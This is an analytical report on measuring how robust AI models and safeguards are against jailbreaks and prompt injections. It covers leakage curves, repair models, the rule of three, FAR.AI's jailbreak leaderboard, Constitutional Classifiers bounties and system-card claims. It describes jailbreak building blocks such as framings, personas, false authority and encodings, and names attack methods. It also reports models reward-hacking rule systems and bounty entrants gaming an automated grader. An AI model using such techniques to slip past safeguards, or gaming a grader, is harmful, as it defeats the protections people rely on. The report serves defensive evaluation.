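An assumption about the undiscovered attacks can narrow the range of possible limits. Suppose that every target that can break has at least a chance ε of breaking in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, so the expected leakage after t rounds, E[L_t], is at least L*(1 − (1 − ε)^t). Rearranged, this becomes

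L* ≤ E[L_t] / (1 − (1 − ε)^t).

The invented chatbot had a leakage of 17% after three rounds. If that was also the expected leakage, the true failure rate is at most 19% when ε is 0.5 and at most 63% when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.01, the formula gives a bound of more than 500%, which doesn't limit the failure rate at all.

Testers can't measure ε, the chance of breaking the hardest remaining target, from the same data because the record of successes includes only targets that broke. For the 40 requests that were later broken through long conversations, the chance had been zero in all three rounds.

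### How long repair takes in the best case

Majumdar and Chavan make a similar assumption about a defense that its developer keeps repairing. There are N possible attacks. In each round, testers find any given unrepaired attack with probability at least ε, the developer repairs whatever they find, and no later update undoes a repair. One attack is then still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N is open can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

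N(1 − ε)^t.

With a million attacks and ε = 1%, this bound stays above 1 for the first 1,374 rounds and so guarantees nothing until then. To be 95% sure that no attack remains, the developer needs about 1,682 rounds, according to the slightly simplified formula ln(N/δ)/ε, where δ is the 5% chance of being wrong. (The unsimplified bound gives 1,673.) At one round a week, 1,682 rounds would take 32 years.

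The number of attacks, N, matters much less than the chance of finding them. With a billion attacks instead of a million, the developer needs 2,372 rounds. With a million attacks and ε = 0.1%, it needs 16,812. So the developer needs an accurate estimate of how hard the hardest attack is to find, though its estimate of N can be off by a factor of a thousand.

The chance of discovery may also shrink over time. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testers will still find an attack eventually if its chances of discovery in successive rounds add up to infinity. For example, if the chance in round t is 1/t, starting from round two, the attack remains undiscovered after round n with probability 1/n, which falls toward zero. If the chance is 1/t² instead, there is a 50% probability that nobody ever finds it. A company that uses a good testing tool less and less often may therefore never find the attack.

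Repairs that block a whole family of attacks save far more time than repairs that block only one. Suppose 10,000 attacks fall into 100 equal families, and testers hit one attack at random each round. If each repair blocks only the attack just hit, the developer needs about 97,900 rounds on average to block them all. If each repair blocks the whole family, the average falls to about 519 rounds. If only half of those family-wide repairs work, the average doubles.

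### When new attacks keep arriving

AI systems gain tools, permissions and longer context windows, and each can make new attacks possible. In many-shot jailbreaking, for instance, the attacker fills a long context window with examples that steer the model toward forbidden behavior, which would not work on a model that accepted only short inputs.

Majumdar and Chavan extend their proof to a growing set of attacks. If every attack has a lasting chance of being discovered once it becomes possible, the developer will eventually block each one, but some attack may still be open at every moment. In their simplest example, the defense learns to block attack number t in round t and never forgets it. The list of attacks is infinite, so attack t + 1 is still open after round t.

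For example, suppose ten new attacks become possible each round, and each open attack has a 20% chance of being found and fixed per round. An attack then stays open for five rounds on average, so in the long run about 50 are open at any time. The testers find about ten of them each round, and their cumulative count rises in a straight line without approaching a limit.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* also models how the number of attackers grows as those who find a flaw draw in others. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover a flaw and their spare repair capacity (the rate at which they can repair flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive). Suppose one flaw arrives each week, defenders take ten weeks on average to discover it, and they can repair 1.5 flaws a week. A flaw then stays open for 12 weeks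 on average. If the number of attackers grows by about 10% a week or more, the expected number of exploits is infinite, because a few flaws stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers. Hiring more people to write repairs would not change this, because discovery is the slower step.

### Repairs that miss the rest of the family

A repair often blocks the attack that testers reported but not related ones. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ordinary software. One AI agent wrote an exploit for a known flaw, a second changed the program until the exploit failed, and the first then attacked the repaired program. Across 101 flaws, the attacking agent found a different exploit of the same flaw in 41% of runs.

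Human programmers make the same mistake. Attackers could make plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives, write files outside the chosen folder. In 2016 its developers added a check that compared folder names letter by letter, so a neighboring folder whose name began with the same letters still passed. They fixed this more than nine years later.

Jailbreak repairs generalize to some extent. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected harmful requests that four small open models had answered, then repaired the models by adjusting their internal activations. Before the repairs, the models refused 18–40% of the requests and their close variants, such as paraphrases and translations. Afterwards they refused between 58.5% and 95.6%, depending on the model and the repair method. These figures probably overstate the protection, because nobody designed the variants to get around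 the repairs. Some repairs also blocked many harmless prompts. One made a model refuse 87% of the harmful prompts but 72% of harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

Whether the curve levels off can depend on which quantity the analyst plots. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules, where the models exploited loopholes and new rules were added to close them. In the five systems that ran for 100 rounds, the models' best scores leveled off early, but the number of loopholes they had found kept rising to the end. Many later exploits used the same mechanism as earlier ones but looked more compliant with the new rules.

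### Updates that undo repairs

An update unrelated to security can still weaken a defense. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that lost some of their safety training after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on harmless material. It reports that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. But a developer who doesn't retest after an update won't know that the model needs this repair.

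New releases can also be easier to attack than old ones. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same automated search against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search's success rate was 21% on the first generation, 19% on the second, 34% on the third and 12% on the fourth. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and treats the pattern as suggestive.

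In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an expanded version of the Fable 5 study mentioned earlier, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with two attack methods and 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newest, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for the last test, so a stronger attacker may explain some of the increase. Either way, extrapolating from the first two results would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

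To catch updates that weaken a defense, Majumdar and Chavan suggest adding every confirmed attack to a test set and rerunning the whole set after each update. The set should also contain harmless requests that the defense must allow, since otherwise a defense could pass by blocking everything. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so blocking each attack in a single retest is not enough.

### Training on earlier rounds

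Developers train their models on the attacks that worked. This can reduce measured leakage without reducing the true failure rate. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot trains it to refuse the exact prompts that got it to comply with 57 of the 100 requests. When testers run those prompts again, measured leakage is 0%. If new wording would still get the chatbot to comply with each of those 57 requests, the true failure rate is still at least 57%.

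Something close to this happened with Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind describe how they trained Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections that they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on the old model and 18% on the new one. But when they ran their three attack methods afresh against Gemini 2.5, the results were much less reassuring:

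| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training weakened the attacks and nearly stopped beam search, which looks for random-seeming strings of text. But in the calendar scenario, the best attack still worked almost every time, so leakage had hardly changed. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference.

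Old attacks can fail on a new model even if nobody has repaired anything. Mitra replayed the attacks developed on each of four Gemma generations against the other three, and they succeeded only 1.4–7.9% of the time. Google could not have trained the first generation against attacks developed on later ones, yet those attacks worked on it only 4.7–7.9% of the time. A search aimed directly at that model reached a 21% success rate. A low success rate for replayed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

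A better test is to withhold some attacks from the people who build the defense. If the defense blocks the withheld attacks as well as the familiar ones, its protection extends beyond the attacks its builders saw. The testers should withhold whole families of attacks, because a near copy of a familiar attack adds little to the test. In the P2Patch experiments, Iranmanesh and colleagues checked each repair against exploits that the AI agents had never seen and that the official fix was known to stop. Ordinary one-pass repairs blocked 78% of these exploits, and repairs that had been through repeated attack blocked 85%.

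Some defenses do very well on attack families withheld from training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector four times, each time withholding a different one of four attack families. The detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained a defense on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, and it rejected 96.4% of attacks. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.6%.

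These results are good evidence that a defense can generalize from one known family to another. But testers can only withhold a family that already exists, and the next one may differ more from the known families than they differ from each other. The Gemini researchers call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable" for this reason. Also, once developers adjust the defense in response to the results, the withheld attacks become part of its training and no longer count as withheld.

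### When a new kind of attacker arrives

In 2022 the US standards institute NIST asked cryptographers for new digital signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. One of the proposals, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover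 weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

Cryptographers already knew the idea behind the attack. They had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow one, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK. In terms of Majumdar and Chavan's model, ε was small for human reviewers and much larger for the AI model. Two years of results from human reviewers contained no information about the AI model's ε.

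An analyst should therefore treat a new kind of attacker as a break in the curve and restart the number of rounds, t, from zero. The earlier failures still count toward the lower bound on the true failure rate, but the earlier rounds without new failures are no longer evidence that few attacks remain.

The same model made a much smaller gain against AES than against HAWK. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. NIST adopted it in 2001, and it has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. The model made the best attack on a weakened version, with seven of the usual ten stages, 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still completely impractical and the full cipher remains unbroken. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the view that a long, varied history of failed attacks is better evidence of security than a short one.

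The AI agents at first concluded that AES was too well studied for them to find anything, and they made even their small gain only after a researcher repeatedly told them to look for new ideas. If the work had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic would have recorded a failed attack even though the agents had hardly tried.

### The case for a limited projection

An analyst who refuses to project at all is of little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the record can sometimes support a forecast. It can do so when the threat model is tightly bounded. The measured failure rates of the two adversarially trained image classifiers, for example, rose by only two or three points over years of public attack. Old attack families can also stay ineffective for a long time. Franco used fixed disguises, such as ciphers and standard role-play, in about 47,000 attempts on each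 of two models, and at most 0.17% succeeded.

A broad sample of attackers allows a forecast that needs no growth curve. Suppose 19 independent teams have each attacked the same defense from scratch, and a 20th comes from the same population of attackers. Before anyone sees the results, each of the 20 is equally likely to do best, so the chance that the 20th beats all the others is at most 1 in 20. In general, the chance that the best of m future teams beats the best of n past ones is at most

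m / (n + m).

This limit holds for any mixture of skill and luck, but it weakens quickly as the forecast covers more future teams. With 19 past teams and 100 future ones, the limit rises to 84%. It doesn't hold if the future teams read the earlier teams' notes or use a better model.

Repeated successful forecasts are the other good argument. If an analyst predicts each round before it happens and keeps being right, the method deserves some trust, but a handful of successes is weak evidence. An analyst whose stated 90% ranges contain the result only 60% of the time would still get five out of five right in 8% of cases. Forecasts made just before a new kind of attacker arrives are the most informative, because the method is most likely to fail then.

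These arguments support projecting the leakage that similar attackers would reach with somewhat more effort. They don't support treating that figure as the true failure rate, unless a proof or an exhaustive search covers everything the threat model allows. A limited projection is defensible under these conditions:

- The threat model, list of targets and rule for judging success were fixed before the first round, and people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions.
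- The defense stayed the same throughout. If the developer repaired or updated it, testers reran all the earlier attacks and started a new curve.
- The attackers had all the knowledge and access that the threat model allows, and they adapted their attacks to the defense.
- Several independent teams took part, including people and the strongest available AI agents, and they used different attack families.
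- The defense blocked withheld families about as well as the families its developer had trained on.
- Effort is measured in a unit that meant roughly the same thing in every round.
- Several growth models with different asymptotes give similar answers over the period of the forecast.
- Earlier forecasts, recorded in advance, were accurate, including at least one made before a new method or a stronger attacker appeared.
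- The projection covers no more than about as much additional effort as the testers have already spent, and it expires when the system gains new tools or a longer context window, or when a new kind of attacker arrives.

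## What does a test show when no attack succeeds?

A test in which every attack fails gives an upper limit on the success rate of attacks drawn in the same way, but no information about other attacks. There is no curve to extrapolate, because the only data are the number of attempts and zero successes. In a large public test in July 2026, every attack on two leading models failed.

### The rule of three

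If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 failed tries, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.3%. That limit is less reassuring than it sounds. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made another 1,000 tries of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

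Here, n must be the number of independent tries. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 ideas with ten near-identical wordings each, n is closer to 100 and the limit is closer to 3%. A judge that misses successful attacks also raises the limit. If all 1,000 prompts are independent but the judge misses a quarter of the successes, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

These corrections are small compared with the effect of changing the attack. In the invented chatbot example, if the rewording program had failed a million times on the 83 requests it never broke, the rule would have put its success rate on them below three in a million. Long conversations would still have broken 40 of them.

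### A thousand random jailbreaks

In the July 2026 test, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four companies' flagship models with the same set of jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI built the jailbreaks from 67 parts, mostly collected from public sources: 23 framings that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 encodings and other transformations, and six follow-up messages. These parts can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI ran 1,000 combinations picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

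The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 other requests, then tried those that passed on all 72.

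| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

By the rule of three, fewer than 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks made from these building blocks alone. The limit is looser for any one framing. Each of the 23 framings appeared in only about 43 random combinations, so up to 7% of the combinations that use it could work.

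The success rate of random combinations is a poor guide to a skilled attacker's. When the expert chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like the random search, the expert found no successful attack on the other two models. This is useful additional evidence, but it is not fully independent, because the expert's combinations and the random ones used the same building blocks. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

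The test left out adaptive attacks because running an adaptive search for every combination and request would have taken too many resources. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. The two zeros therefore come from the models on which a static test is least informative. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that with enough effort his team can still find a universal jailbreak for all of these models.

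The automated judges may also have missed some successes. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. They must miss a smaller share for strong jailbreaks, because ten expert combinations passed the bar in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, no jailbreak passed it in biology on any of the four models in the table, and those zeros are less reliable than the others.

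A model without a universal jailbreak can still have high leakage. For example, ten narrow jailbreaks that each work on a different tenth of the requests would together work on every request, though none would count as universal.

Gray Swan, a security company that stress-tests models for their developers, covers some newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

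### Where the $14,000 comes from

Timm and colleagues estimate an attacker's cost by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of attempts needed to test a candidate jailbreak, the number of candidates tested before one works, and a correction for duplicates.

When a test finds no jailbreak, the third quantity, the share of candidates that work, is unknown, but the rule of three gives an upper bound. If none of 1,000 candidates works, the rule puts the share at no more than about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker must try at least 334 candidates on average to find one that works. Confirming that a candidate is universal takes 103 attempts, a number chosen so that a candidate with a true success rate of 75% would pass by luck only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 85% would pass 80% of the time. Multiplying 334 by 103 gives about 34,400 attempts,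 which cost $14,200 at roughly 41 cents each.

This figure depends almost entirely on the size of the test rather than on the model. It is the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found no successful attack, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 random combinations and none had succeeded, the figure would have been ten times higher for the same models.

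The bound also looks too high for a sensible attacker, who would drop a bad candidate after a few attempts. Timm and colleagues assume such an attacker elsewhere in their calculations, with the same eight-request screen that FAR.AI used. But the bound is $14,200 with or without the screen, so it evidently includes the cost of all 103 attempts on nearly every candidate. If almost every candidate were dropped after eight attempts, the attacker would need only about 2,700 attempts, or $1,100 at the same price per attempt.

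Even without a screen, $14,200 limits only the average cost across attackers. If three in 1,000 candidates work, half of attackers will find one within their first 231, for less than $10,000.

The correction for duplicates applies only when a test finds jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap of two jailbreaks as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring blocks that every candidate contains. For ten equally reliable jailbreaks in which every pair has an overlap of ρ, the correction multiplies the search effort by 1 + 9ρ, so an overlap of one half multiplies it by 5.5. This adjustment is questionable for a random search, which will hit one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The overlap is more useful as a guide to repair, since one fix may block all ten near-copies.

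Timm and colleagues also varied their assumptions, which changed the dollar amounts a lot but never the ranking of the models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median cost across the five domains was $393 with the eight-request screen and $3,300 without it. They also tried confirmation tests of 21 to 441 attempts. Costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the $14,200 bound would range from about $3,000 to $61,000.

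FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. That figure compares the lower bound of $14,000 for the two stronger models with $58 for Grok 4.5, which is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. If the attacker runs the full test on every candidate in all cases, the median cost is $925 for Grok 4.5 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two stronger models then cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 and at least four times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real gap could be far larger, because nobody knows how much a random search would have to spend to break the two stronger models.

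### What does a break cost?

FAR.AI's dollar figures measure the cost of breaking a defense rather than how often it fails. If a sufficiently determined attacker will break the defense, its developer may care more about that cost. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers this way, by the amount of computation needed to break them.

Cost has the same problem as leakage, but in the opposite direction, because a new attack can only lower the known cost of a break or leave it unchanged. A successful attack therefore gives an upper limit on the true cost, but a failed one gives a lower limit only for attackers who use the same method.

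*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of requests broken against the average computation spent on each. It counts the arithmetic operations performed by the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. The computation needed to break half of the requests is a convenient summary of the curve.

Measuring the computation an attack needs can distinguish models with similar attack success rates. Within ten tries, an attack using ready-made templates succeeded on 99% of HarmBench requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 94% against the largest, but succeeding on half of the requests took 2.8 times as much computation on the largest model. For a gradient attack, the ratio was 20. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation, which accounts for most of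 the 20-fold increase. Only a little comes from greater resistance.

The computation an attacker needs also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. After the training, PAIR needed 43% more computation to break half of the requests. The gradient attack, however, broke 67% of requests on the safety-trained model, up from 36% on the original, and a developer who tested only with PAIR would have missed this increase.

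When an attack doesn't break 50% of requests within ten tries, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the number of operations it needs as infinite. On one model, PAIR had broken 42% of requests when the tries ran out, so the infinite value there reflects only how short the test was. Counting operations also leaves out the time people spend inventing an attack, which may be the largest part of the effort behind a new one.

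Xander Davies leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that looks for universal jailbreaks before and after models are released. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the team had broken every model it tried. One model took about 10 minutes, and another released six months later took more than seven hours. The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for biological weapons to about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. By the summer of 2026, Gleave estimated that FAR.AI's experts needed on the "order of weeks" to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models.

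Hours measure human effort better than computation does, but they depend on what the experts already know. The first model took 10 minutes because the team already had a public attack that worked. Davies calls the measure rough and says attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is therefore good evidence that the second model was harder for that team to break at that time, but it doesn't predict how long a team with better tools would need a year later.

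A company can offer a prize for a jailbreak. If a $15,000 prize remains unclaimed, probably nobody who took part could produce the jailbreak for much less than $15,000 worth of effort. The inference fails if capable people never enter, or if they can earn more by keeping or selling the jailbreak.

The number of capable entrants can also change. Gray Swan ran its first public contest in September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. Fredrikson said that these attacks take more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. Fewer successes in a later contest could therefore reflect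 fewer skilled contestants as well as stronger models.

### Finding a jailbreak once and using it many times

All these measures estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak, but attackers pay that cost only once. If finding a jailbreak costs F, each use costs u, and attackers use it m times before the developer blocks it, the cost per use is

F/m + u.

If F is $14,200 and an attacker uses the jailbreak 1,000 times, the search adds about $14 to the cost of each use. If the developer detects and blocks the jailbreak after 20 uses, the search adds $710 to each. The developer can therefore make attacks more expensive by detecting and blocking jailbreaks faster, even if they are no harder for attackers to find.

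Gleave compares jailbreaks of the best-defended models to zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. An attacker can exploit one quietly against a few targets, but heavy use gets it noticed and fixed. Retraining a whole model is slow, but a developer can retrain an external filter quickly and cheaply. Retraining the filter works only if the developer can see the attacks, so it offers no protection once attackers have their own copy of the model's weights.

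A jailbreak's rating can reflect how easily others can reuse it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade each jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and how much capability it gives the attacker. A jailbreak that took an expert three weeks to find could still get a severe rating if anyone could then paste it into a chat window.

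Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Researchers at Anthropic tested two that split up the harmful request and disguised the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't reduce this loss, because it occurs every time the jailbreak is used. But the loss varies widely between jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

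### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, have one of the longest public records of tests in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first bounty. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, and none had answers to all ten questions.

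Anthropic traced one apparent success to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The company did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, although a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

Leakage was also much higher than the headline result suggests, at 100%, because participants broke all ten questions. At the half-detail standard, the hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because the most successful participants mainly exploited the automated grader, either by rewording the harmful questions as innocent-looking ones or by getting the model to write very long answers. Anthropic paid out $95,000, although nobody earned the full prize.

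The tested system was also too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built versions that people could use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties for jailbreaking four of them, this time with eight questions. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions at half detail, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

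| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier: reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage: a cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production: a check of the model's internal activity, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

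The first bounty produced no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but attackers later found four against the last-generation system, reporting an average of 27 hours each. The first result didn't carry over to a system that was practical to deploy. This doesn't mean that attackers in the first bounty missed jailbreaks in the system they tested, because the later system refused about 600 times less traffic, protected a different model and was tested with different questions.

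The absence of universal jailbreaks on the production system is weak evidence that it is harder to break than the last-generation system. The older system received 78% of the two systems' combined queries, so if both were equally easy to break, all four universal jailbreaks would still have been found on it 37% of the time. The high-risk jailbreak counts, one on the production system and 13 on the older one, are somewhat better evidence of improvement, but under the same assumption, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

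The rule of three also applies to hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound for similar people is about one per 580 hours. The 27-hour average for the last-generation system is not comparable, because it excludes the time that unsuccessful participants spent.

The two-stage system's zero came from almost three times as many queries as the production system's. If the two-stage system had been as weak as the last-generation one, there would have been only a 9% chance of seeing no universal jailbreaks. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rule of three had put the success rate of the bounty's participants at no more than about one universal jailbreak per 190,000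 queries. That limit may well have been correct for them, because the outside experts were different attackers testing the same system.

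## How should developers report robustness to unknown attacks?

A developer can't test its defense against attacks nobody has invented, but it can report who attacked the defense, how hard they tried, what they broke, and when the results go out of date. It can also report how quickly it notices and repairs a break. The headline claims AI companies made for their models in 2026 included only some of this information.

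### Claims in recent system cards

AI companies publish many of their safety tests in system cards, documents that describe a model at its release. The claims below about Claude come from the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI published the claims about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The last claim comes from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

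| Model | Claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | More than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks | How many the search found, and whether it was still finding them at the end |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity cyber jailbreak | How long people looked, and how many less severe ones they found |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Best result of any Claude model on an outside prompt injection benchmark | The success rate, and how many tries each attacker had |
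| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the attackers adapted to Astra |
| GPT-6 Sol | Scored 97.13% for robustness to prompt injection | How failures add up when an attacker tries again |

The full cards contain more than these headlines. Anthropic's card has one section on the company's own attempts to get past the cyber safeguards and another on outside testers' attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreaks from multi-turn ones. But the tests can change from one card to the next. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a section for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for static ones.

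Astra's failure rate on the cyber tests fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is good evidence that the new training works against the attacks in those tests. The drop would be weaker evidence about new attacks if the test attacks came from attacks on older models, like the old prompt injections that Google DeepMind replayed against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's paper on that work is a better example of reporting than any line in the table because it also gives the success rates of new attacks by three named methods.

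The score for GPT-6 Sol has a different problem. If it is the share of attacks that the model withstood, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who plants 24 injections has an even chance that at least one works. But if all the failures come from a few scenarios, the model might fail every time in those and never in the others. The average could be the same in both cases, so a report needs to give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts.

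OpenAI's search for attacks used 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. Researchers had nonetheless found a universal jailbreak by August 2026 that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Either OpenAI's search had missed it or the repairs that followed didn't cover it. A large search effort is informative only when reported with what it found, and only about the kinds of attack it covered.

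A good result against one kind of attack is also weak evidence about another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government cut off access to it because of a reported cyber jailbreak. The benchmark didn't test for jailbreaks, so the two reports are consistent.

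### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) divides safeguard evaluation into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they work, plans further assessments after release, and justifies why all this is enough. The document deals with unknown attacks mainly in the fourth step, where the developer decides in advance how often it will test again and what news, such as a new attack method, would make it test sooner.

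*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a 2025 paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, gives an example of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hypothetical developer in the paper hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort they need. It then uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers would give up.

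Suppose 1,000 people a year want help with a weapon. Of these, 500 would spend an hour getting past the safeguards, but only 20 would spend 50 hours. If a jailbreak takes about 50 hours to find, about 20 people get help. If somebody then posts a method that takes an hour, the number rises to 500, although the model hasn't changed. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps updating its estimate after release, so it can treat a new method as a fall in the effort required and respond. This deals with unknown attacks more directly than a one-time test does, but it works only if the developer learns of the method before many attackers use it.

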